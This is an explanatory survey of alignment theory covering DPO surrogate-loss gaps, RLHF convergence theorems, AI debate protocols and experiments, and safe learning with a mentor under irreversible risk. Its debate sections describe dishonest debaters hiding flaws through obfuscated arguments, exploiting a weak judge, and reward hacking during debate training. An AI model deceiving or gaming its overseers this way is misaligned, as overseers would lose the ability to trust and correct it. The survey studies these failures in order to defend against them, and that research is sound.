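Ranking accuracy is also a poor target. Early in training, it rose with the win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge preferred the model's response to a baseline's. Later, accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling while the win rate dropped, so getting closer to the optimum of a training loss can make the responses worse. These results are from 2024 and cover models with at most about 7 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer models, but the formulas don't depend on model size.

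### When a good loss hides wrong rankings

Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of misranked pairs, so DPO and reward-model training use a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that, for a broad type of model class, a model whose surrogate loss is close to the lowest possible for its class need not rank nearly as well as possible.

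The proof uses pairs of responses so similar that no model in the class can give them very different scores. Suppose the scores can differ by at most 0.01, and β is 1. The loss is then 0.688 for the best model, 0.693 for one that scores both responses equally, and 0.698 for the worst model, which prefers the wrong response by the full 0.01. The worst model's loss is only 0.01 higher than the best model's, even though it ranks every pair wrongly and the best model ranks every pair correctly. Since the scores can be arbitrarily close, no bound based on this difference in loss can rule out a ranking error of 100%.

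The plain-language summary of Mohri and Zhong's *Mind the Gap* describes a model that appears perfect on the surrogate loss but still ranks responses incorrectly. That description is correct only if "perfect" means as good as the model class allows. A misranked pair always has a loss of at least ln 2, so an average loss of 0.07 means that at most about 10% of pairs are misranked. "Misranked" here refers to the scores inside the DPO loss, which compare the model with its starting point, rather than the raw probabilities that Chen and colleagues used. With real preferences, though, the loss rarely gets that low. If 70% of raters agree on each pair, the lowest possible average loss is 0.61, so by the same argument up to 88% of pairs could be misranked.

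The fix is to require every score difference to be at least γ. In the simplest case, the excess ranking error is then at most the excess loss divided by βγ. For an excess loss of 0.05, this bound is 5% when βγ = 1, but 500% when βγ = 0.01, which rules nothing out.

An ordinary neural network can't obey this rule strictly. If its preference between two responses reverses as the prompt changes gradually, the difference in scores has to pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore change the loss to penalize differences smaller than γ, and they add a term to the bound for margins the model fails to reach. Their version of DPO, SA-DPO, requires a smaller margin for responses with similar meanings, so that training doesn't force an artificial difference between the scores of paraphrases.

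They also prove that minimizing the ordinary DPO loss leads to correct rankings if there are finitely many possible comparisons, preferences are deterministic, and the model can scale up its scores without limit. This is consistent with the negative result, since a model class that can scale up any correct ranking can separate even very similar responses. But deterministic preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, where finite rewards always leave some chance of either choice. Early stopping also limits how far the scores can grow, so the negative result may describe practical training better.

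In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO reached the target margin on 58.0% of test pairs and SA-DPO on 72.3%. SA-DPO won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of response quality, a modest improvement. The margin figures don't measure how many ranking errors came from the surrogate loss, so it is unclear how much the problem matters in practice.

### What the 2026 theorems add

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies the gradient methods that carry out policy optimization, which earlier analyses usually treated as an exact step. It uses stability, which means that replacing one training prompt should barely change the result. After T steps of stochastic gradient ascent on n prompts, the bound on the shortfall from the optimum is of order T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is 0.32 after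 10,000 steps and 0.1 after 100 million.

Their assumptions are also far from practice. One is that training uses the true reward, so the bound does not include the reward model's errors. Another is that the reward is linear in d fixed features, and the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt must be linearly independent. A prompt can therefore have at most d possible responses, and d would be a few thousand for a typical network.

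In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove convergence for SAIL, a method in which the model being trained generates the responses that people compare. They assume a log-linear policy, where the log-probability of a response is a linear function of fixed features, up to a constant. For the original SAIL objective, they can guarantee a well-behaved shape only close to the starting model. In that region, the model can't predict any preference stronger than about 59% to 41%, so it can't learn much.

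They therefore add a second penalty for moving away from a reference model, and prove that training then converges to the best policy within a limited distance of the start. This policy is the optimum of the modified objective, and a stronger penalty keeps it closer to the reference model. The closest practical match to the theorem's setting is training only the last layer of a network, which they do in some experiments. They also test LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to many layers, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

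Human judgement may be systematically wrong, for example because raters favour long answers. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, allow the probability of each preference to be wrong by up to ρ. Reversing a label changes the loss by β|h|, where h is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. The worst allowed error therefore adds exactly ρβ times the average of |h| to the loss. Training on the SAIL loss plus this penalty protects against every error of up to ρ, including systematic ones. The penalty works by discouraging the model from strongly preferring one response over another.

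However, the permitted errors can be very small. The theorem requires ρ to be less than the smallest probability of any preference, so if raters choose one response over another 99% of the time, ρ must be below 0.01. A bias towards long answers could easily be larger than that. The convergence result covers log-linear policies with a finite set of responses, and it guarantees only that training approaches a point where small changes no longer help much, though much better policies may exist elsewhere.

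Kang's result is the most optimistic. Kang considers only the response that the learned reward ranks highest, and proves that the total regret of online RLHF stays below a constant however long training continues. With a fixed dataset, the expected regret shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. Kang assumes realizability, an exact fit to the data, and a fixed margin between the best response to each prompt and every other supported response.

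That last assumption is doubtful because most good answers have an equally good variant with one word changed. An ordinary language model also gives some probability to every text, so the best response would have to be better than all others. The result is more plausible when a reward model chooses from a short list of clearly different answers.

### Parts of the pipeline without a guarantee

These convergence theorems assume fixed features, so none of them covers training a whole network. Training every layer also changes the features, and the objective no longer has the shape that the proofs use. Developers can compare last-layer training with full training on the same data. If the two behave very differently, the log-linear theorems are weak evidence about the full model.

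None of these theorems traces an error from a rater, through a learned reward network and many gradient steps, to the final model's responses. Each assumes that at least one of these stages is exact or very simple. Combining the theorems doesn't solve this, because a bound that assumes the true reward doesn't apply to a learned reward without a further argument about how the error spreads.

Each guarantee also covers only the training stage it describes. A theorem that bounds how far the model moves from π_ref during RLHF doesn't limit what later training does, so developers need to repeat their measurements on the final model.

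As with average regret, a good average over prompts can hide rare but serious failures. Even methods with explicit safety limits usually control only an average. Du and colleagues add to the objective a cost for harmful responses and bound the expected cost, because keeping the cost of every possible response below the limit is hard with neural networks. Suppose the limit is 0, 99% of responses have a cost of −0.1, and 1% are very harmful, with a cost of 9. The average cost is −0.009, so the model meets the limit.

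## Checking debate, where human judgement is the oracle

RLHF and DPO rely on people to compare whole responses. Researchers designed debate for answers that people can't judge as a whole, and its theory uses human judgement as an oracle only for small questions. Since 2018, researchers have replaced several unrealistic assumptions in that theory with weaker ones, and each change has shown which assumption to examine next.

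### A limited judge and unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) models the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Alone, the judge can solve problems in the class P. If one AI presents a solution for checking, the judge can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. With two debaters who take turns and play perfectly, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

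One of their examples is counting primes. There are 82,025 primes up to 2^20, which is about a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026, and Bob disagrees.

1. Alice says how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If she gives the true number, 43,390, she is committed to 38,636 in the upper half, which is one too many.
2. Bob says which half contains the error, and Alice divides that half in the same way.
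3. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The judge only has to do some subtraction and one easy check. For primes up to 2^200, the debate takes 200 rounds. But Bob, the honest debater, has to know the true count in each range, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^100, or 10^30, steps, which is more than any real debater could carry out. Irving and colleagues call these complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve all of PSPACE.

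### Human judgement as an oracle

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest debater to be efficient too. They assume that a program of T steps could solve the problem, and that some of its steps are questions for a person. In their example, the program is a set of written instructions for reviewing studies of caffeine and learning. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which takes human judgement. The simplest version of the debate has three steps:

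1. Alice writes out a transcript of the whole program, including her predictions of the human answers.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, putting at most one question to a person. If the step is right, Alice's answer stands. If it is wrong, the judge rejects her answer.

If Alice's transcript is correct, Bob has no wrong step to point out. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the program himself. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater. The debate needs only one human answer, while checking a million-step program directly could take a million.

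The table gives the resource requirements up to constant factors. S is the program's memory, l is the length of one question, and K measures how sensitive the program is to small changes in human judgement. With cross-examination, the participants can question separate copies of a debater, and the judge doesn't have to read the whole transcript.

| Human answers | Cross-examination | Time for each debater | Time for the judge | Questions to people |
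|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | No | T log T | S log T | 1 |
| Always the same | Yes | T log T | l log T | 1 |
| Partly random | Yes | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

Competition between debaters matters here because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, the classic theorems about a weak judge questioning a single powerful AI fail once a computation includes an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops efficient protocols with only one AI for some such computations.

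### Judges who make mistakes

When human answers are partly random, Alice predicts probabilities. For example, she might say that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks multiple raters and compares the share who find one with her prediction.

The constant K limits how much small errors can add up. If every answer's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the program's final result must change by less than Kδ. Suppose a program approves a document only if raters accept all of its 1,000 clauses. If each clause's chance of acceptance falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of approval falls from 100% to about 37%, so K is more than 600. K² is then more than 360,000, so the debate requires no fewer human judgements than asking about every clause.

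Even when K is small, debate can require an impractical number of human answers. In the published protocol, the judge settles a dispute with 192d² ln 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, that is about 20 million answers to the same question. The proof in Lean uses different constants, and a less cautious calculation would give a smaller number, but the judge would still have to estimate a probability to within 1/600. That takes about 600,000 answers for 99% confidence if opinion is evenly divided. Each debate also has only a 60% chance of reaching the right result, so 99% reliability requires a majority vote over about 130 debates.

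Random errors average out across raters, but errors that the raters share do not. The theorem defines the correct answer as the one the program would give if the human oracle answered every question. If nearly all raters overlook the same statistical mistake, an honest Alice predicts that they will overlook it, and the debate can reach a false conclusion without contradicting the theorem.

Suppose instead that careful experts define the right answers, while hurried raters judge the debates, and the two groups disagree on 10 of a program's 10,000 steps. A random check would hit one of these steps 0.1% of the time, but a debater who knows the raters' weaknesses can steer every debate towards one of them. We therefore can't infer much about how often the right side wins from the raters' average accuracy of 99.9%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is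 wrong on some questions.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out an argument in which people could judge every step. An AI may know a much shorter way to reach the answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this with a second oracle, which represents heuristics the AI has learned. This oracle can answer some questions that people can't, and each of its answers has a longer explanation in steps that people can judge.

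Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes 1,000 human-judgeable steps to explain. The full explanation has a million steps. A debate with two levels should avoid most of this work:

1. Alice writes her 1,000-step transcript.
2. Bob picks a step that he says is wrong.
3. Alice writes the 1,000-step explanation of that step only.
4. Bob picks a step in the explanation, and the judge checks it with at most one human question.

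Alice writes only 2,000 steps instead of a million. With more levels the saving would be larger still.

The method fails if Bob doesn't know which step to pick. The second oracle may have no answer to any of the 1,000 questions in Alice's transcript. Alice can then give an obfuscated argument, making up the answers so that exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. If Bob guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false step. To be certain of finding it, he has to expand every step, which brings the total back to a million.

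Prime numbers again provide an example. Let x be the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no one knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers below x into intervals, and says that none of the intervals contains a factor. Both debaters know that her claim is false for at least one interval, but neither can say which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the same problem arose naturally outside cryptography, in earlier debate experiments by Beth Barnes.

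*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test Alice with a problem whose solution he already knows. He can multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If the copy claims to know that there are none in an interval containing one of his primes, he can prove it wrong. But this works only when Bob can create a problem together with its solution, which is too hard for some kinds of problem. A reader of the post also pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that the researchers did not know how to make this protocol work, but that a different one was on the way.

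### Prover-estimator debate

In that protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, Alice, the prover, breaks claims into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Bob estimates the probability of the main claim. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice divides the claim into q subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for these.
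3. A random draw from Bob's new probabilities gives a verdict on the main claim. If it differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human answer takes the place of the random draw.

The stakes grow by a constant factor each round, so that Bob loses more when he is caught than he gained by lying earlier.

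To see how this helps against obfuscation, suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice knows no more than he does, so she can't predict which of his estimates are too high or too low and can't exploit the errors.

The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument and ρ measures how unstable it is. This requires that she can answer every subclaim herself. For a dishonest Alice, there is always some Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

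(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a smaller η requires a larger Bob. This second part needs no assumption about stability, so Bob can still resist a false argument that is unstable. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she may lose.

### What stability requires

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. This bound must hold however the subclaims' errors are correlated.

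Suppose a claim about a drug depends on a majority of nine studies, six of which support it. The majority reverses only if at least two of those six are wrong. If two of the six, chosen at random each time, are always wrong, then each of the six is wrong one third of the time and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 3.

If a proof needs all nine of its lemmas and exactly one of them, chosen at random, is wrong, then each lemma has only a one in nine chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails. Here ρ is 9, the highest possible value for nine subclaims.

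This difference determines how easily Bob can hide a lie. Suppose the main claim is true but he gives it a probability of 10%, an error of 0.9. To stay consistent, he also has to understate the subclaims. With the studies, at least one of his estimates must be off by 0.3, but with the lemmas, it is enough for each to be off by 0.1. If the argument has the same form at five levels, the error left for the human to detect can be as small as 0.9/3⁵ (0.0037) for the studies and 0.9/9⁵ (0.000015) for the lemmas. A useful training signal needs on the order of ρ^d debates, which is 243 for the studies and 59,049 for the lemmas, the latter being no better than choosing subclaims at random.

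Even a low rate of human error can also outweigh such small differences. In the example with the studies, Bob could give the last claim a probability of 99.63% when it is certainly true. If raters confirm true claims only 99% of the time, his estimate looks too high instead of too low, and an honest Alice loses on average.

Bob's workload can be enormous too. The theorem's bound on his size, in operations that may each include a call to a model like Alice, is of order

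q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question. With q = 9, ρ = 3, d = 5 and a target accuracy of 95%, this is about 10^20 times n, before constants. The full argument has only 9⁵, or 59,049, pieces at the lowest level. This is an upper bound, so a much smaller Bob may be good enough. But the bound grows with depth as ρ^(2d), while the full argument grows as q^d, so the theorem promises savings on deep arguments only if ρ² is less than q.

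### Does this solve the original problem?

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explicitly leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. A claim has a stable argument whenever enough independent evidence supports it, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is independent.

In a comment on that post, Barnes, who had first described the obfuscated arguments problem, praised the formal work but said it should not much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. Barnes thought the hard part had always been accepting sound but delicate arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, rather than simply rejecting anything that might be obfuscated. Barnes also noted that requiring stability excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof where every step must be correct.

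Geoffrey Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and said most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who has also worked on debate, asked why the result should not change people's views, since it shows dishonest arguments need not win. Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post.

Barnes seems right about this. Many important arguments, including most mathematical proofs and many claims that software is secure, depend on every part being correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs and leaving the rest to debate. That would work for a proof, but not for a long chain of informal reasoning.

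Another reader asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theorem assumes debaters with similar knowledge, such as two copies of one model, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. Charlie Steiner asked about systematic human bias, such as a tendency to believe positive claims. Irving replied that debate is a faster way to carry out a very large evaluation by humans, so if bias makes the full evaluation unsafe, the faster version may be unsafe too.

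### A guarantee about equilibrium

The 2018 paper expressed two hopes, that honesty is the best strategy in every equilibrium and that self-play training can find an equilibrium. The later theorems address only the first. The theorem for prover-estimator debate concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. If the argument is stable and Alice can answer its subclaims, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind.

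"Approximate" here means that neither player can gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by switching strategy. For 95% accuracy in the example with ρ = 3 and d = 5, this limit is 0.01/729, or about 0.000014, in a game where the payoff from a single round can be as high as 1. Each of the two assumptions about the argument may fail on at most about one question in 73,000. If training stops when Alice could still gain 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing about her accuracy.

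The proof doesn't provide a way to train Bob either. It constructs him with a form of gradient descent that needs the true answers at every step, which would take exponential computing time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this algorithm "cannot be run". The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but ordinary training may not find him.

Alignment researchers have disagreed in online discussions about how much to rely on such results. One view is that they are analogies that show how powerful a method is in theory. On this view, it may even be a bad sign if a method's ideal equilibrium solves a very large class of problems, because no real model can be at that equilibrium. The reply was that equilibrium arguments may not apply to real models, but that this is a reason to look for guarantees that hold away from equilibrium and need not count against the method.

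Doubly-efficient debate is more than an analogy in one respect, because a real computer can carry out the honest debater's strategy. Training still has to find that strategy, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has to assume separately that training converges.

### Experiments with hidden information

The first experiment came close to testing the equilibrium, because the debaters planned their moves with a search that had full access to the judge and so played much better than ordinary trained models would. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits that the debaters could see and the judge could not. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and between them they revealed six pixels. The judge, a small neural network, identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. With debate, the right answer won 88.9% of the time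 if the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% otherwise.

Later experiments hid a text instead. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could quote from a passage that the human judges had not read. Debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that this advantage shrinks when the judge can also see the passage. Some of the gain therefore comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge, and a judge who already has all the evidence still has to evaluate the reasoning.

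### Experiments without hidden information

Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a copy of that model acted as a critic that was free to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this setup with consultancy using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers.

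| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

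The debater's lead in solving problems doesn't predict these results. In the programming tests, debate failed for the pair with the largest lead. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. The gain also depended on the prompt, and a simpler one cut it to 7.3 points for the largest Qwen pair.

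Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers, which is useful in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. But removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the theory, debate's power comes from narrowing a dispute over many rounds, so these results are better evidence for the value of criticism by a second model than for the theorems.

### Human judges and panels

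In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

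This is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but much weaker evidence that people can serve as the oracle in the theorems. Guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy, and the judges' final accuracy might be no better than that. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after, and the margin of error for a group of that size is about 10 points. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit extended to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their p-value for this change is 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance.

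When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges. There is no clear general ranking of human and AI judges.

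Panels test whether judges' errors are independent. If seven judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no type or size of panel significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. Shared errors would explain the AI judges' lack of improvement. In panels without diverse members, judges in the minority also abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected mistaken ones.

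### Training on the judge's verdict

Most of these experiments do not train the debaters to win. Such training gives debaters a reason to look for the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

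Developers can look for this by including questions with known answers throughout training and recording how often the judge picks the right side. If the judge's accuracy on these questions falls as training continues, the debaters are probably learning to exploit the judge. A debater's win rate can't show this, because it rises whether the debater gets better at arguing or at deceiving. Developers should test the judge on fresh debates by the current models, since a judge who does well on last month's transcripts may not recognize a deceptive argument the models have learned since.

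## Checking whether low regret means safe behaviour

Average regret can be a misleading measure of safety, much as a debater's win rate can rise while its honesty falls. Suppose that in each round an agent has a 0.0001 chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can undo. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is only 0.0001, but the chance of getting through 100,000 rounds without a catastrophe is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.00005.

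### Average loss and total risk

An agent whose average regret tends to zero can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. This happens if the chance of catastrophe in round t is 0.01/√t, although the agent becomes steadily safer and its regret is sublinear even against a comparator that never causes a catastrophe.

| Rounds | Average chance of catastrophe per round | Chance of no catastrophe so far |
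|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.00006 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0000002% |

For a 99% chance of surviving 100,000 rounds, the average risk per round has to be about one in ten million. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret, which means that the total regret, not just the average, tends to zero as the planned number of rounds grows. This compares separate runs of different lengths, since the total risk can't shrink during a single run. An agent that expects a longer run has to be more careful from the start.

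### Why the usual bounds assume recoverable mistakes

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

Theorists usually avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes through their assumptions. Some sometimes reset the agent to its starting point, and others assume that it can always return to any earlier state. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent with the best policy from the states the agent itself has reached. An agent that has chosen Hell then has almost no regret, because no policy could do better from there. If the agent is instead compared with a policy that chooses Heaven at the start, and rewards are 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, its regret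 over T rounds is T − 1.

The bound for the Hedge algorithm has the same limitation, because the learner and the comparator face the same sequence of losses whatever the learner does. It therefore helps to check whether a theorem evaluates the comparator on the learner's path or on the comparator's own.

### Agents that never stop exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove an even more discouraging result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best that is possible from its current position. This forgives all past mistakes, so it demands much less than low regret from the start. Even so, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The argument has three steps:

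1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only a finite number of times. Another possible world matches everything it has seen so far, except that one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent must do well in that world too, so it has to keep trying the plan.
2. If a plan has at least a 0.001 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 tries. With unlimited tries, destruction is certain.
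3. The only way to escape is for the opportunities to stop arising. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself has probably lost most of its power to act.

The proof needs the No Heaven assumption, that the real environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever. If it did, the agent would have nothing better to look for. The theorem also gives no time limit, so destruction could take an extremely long time.

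The most demanding condition is that the agent must do well in every computable world, however far-fetched. An agent that weighs risks by their probability can reasonably stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives either 0 or 1. The prior assigns a 50% chance that the risky action always gives 0, and a 25% chance that it gives 1 from the start. Trying it once at the beginning raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if a try at step 100 fails, the chance that the risky action will ever give 1 is only about 1%, and another try would lower the expected value to at most 0.46. The agent sensibly stops exploring, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

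No deployed system is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, so the theorem is stronger evidence against asymptotic optimality as a goal than for any prediction about deployed systems. In the limit, the paper's mentor-guided agent, Mentee, does at least as well as its mentor and almost never needs to ask for help. But no real computer can maintain the beliefs Mentee needs about every computable environment.

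### A mentor instead of trial and error

Plaut and colleagues avoid these beliefs. In each round t, their agent sees a situation x_t and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ_t(x, a) be the chance that action a in situation x causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of surviving the whole run. If m(x) is the mentor's action and a_t is the agent's, the regret is

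R_T = ∏ₜ μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − ∏ₜ μ_t(x_t, a_t).

The agent never observes μ_t, because in real life we see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent's behaviour therefore can't depend on μ_t, which has the advantage that the positive results hold for every μ_t that meets the assumptions.

The main assumption is local generalization. For some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

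|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The assumption is that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a doctor would probably treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray much like a 3.1 mm spot. Even if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption still holds as long as the system represents the two spots as very different.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove this is impossible with a sublinear number of requests, even under their other assumptions.

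### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Even with local generalization, an agent that asks a sublinear number of questions can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly dangerous action, and learning which is which in one section doesn't help the agent tell them apart in the others. Situations arrive at random from the whole interval.

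Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It can learn about at most 10% of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong in about 45% of all rounds. The risk from a wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to 0.00005 in the middle, averaging 0.000025. Over 450,000 wrong actions, these risks add up to about 11, which leaves the agent with a survival chance of about 0.00001, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

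The number of sections can be neither too large nor too small. With as many sections as rounds, each mistake would be so minor that even an agent that was always wrong would survive at least 60% of the time. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could learn every section. For any sublinear number of questions, Plaut and colleagues can choose a number of sections in between, and the worst-case regret then tends to 1, its maximum. This worst case depends on a mentor whose behaviour has no pattern from one section to the next.

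### When asking for help works

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite Littlestone dimension (the number of mistakes that an adversary can force) is sufficient. A finite VC dimension (the largest number of situations that the class can label in every possible way) is also sufficient if the situations the agent encounters come from distributions that are not too concentrated.

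The algorithm combines an ordinary online learner with a rule for asking. Suppose there are 100 million rounds, two actions, and one feature that describes each situation. Let L be 1 and the Littlestone dimension be 10.

1. The agent asks at random in 1% of rounds and learns only from those answers. A learner that saw every answer would make at most 10 mistakes. With one answer in 100, the limit rises to an expected 1,000.
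2. It also asks whenever its planned action is one that the mentor has not taken within a distance of 0.0001. A mistake in any other situation adds at most 0.0001 to the risk.
3. The total added risk is therefore at most 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1.

Ignoring constant factors, the agent needs about a million requests, plus roughly 20,000 for unfamiliar situations. With n features, both the added risk and the share of rounds with a request shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is very slow when n is large. With 10 features, reaching the same 1% rate and added risk would take about 10^44 rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear in such cases, and suggest that starting with recorded data could help a lot.

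*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al.) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then follow separate paths. If the agent's actions add at most R to the total risk, its regret is at most (T + 1)R. The T·R term accounts for the loss from being in worse states for up to T rounds, and the remaining R accounts for the loss from taking worse actions in those states.

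With R = 0.1, the average regret can be as high as 0.1 per round, which would allow a 10% chance of losing everything in the first round. Regret also depends on when a catastrophe happens. A catastrophe in the last 1% of the run removes at most 1% of the possible reward, even if its effects last long afterwards. The product of survival chances is a better measure of safety because it gives early and late catastrophes equal weight.

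### What the mentor and the computer have to provide

The theorem treats the mentor as an oracle with the following properties:

- The mentor answers every request before the agent acts, for as long as the agent runs.
- The mentor follows a fixed policy and always chooses the same action in the same situation. Someone who answers differently when tired doesn't qualify.
- The policy belongs to the class that the agent searches, which is another realizability assumption.
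- The mentor is almost perfectly safe. If the mentor has a 0.0001 chance of catastrophe per round, over 100,000 rounds even a reckless agent has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no safe enough mentor, it may be better not to build it.

The agent must also measure exactly how far each situation is from earlier ones. In effect, it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. The guarantee is sensitive to detection errors because a mistake in an unfamiliar situation can make catastrophe certain. If the detector overlooked the danger in just one of the 1,000 mistakes above, the added risk could be near 1 instead of 0.1.

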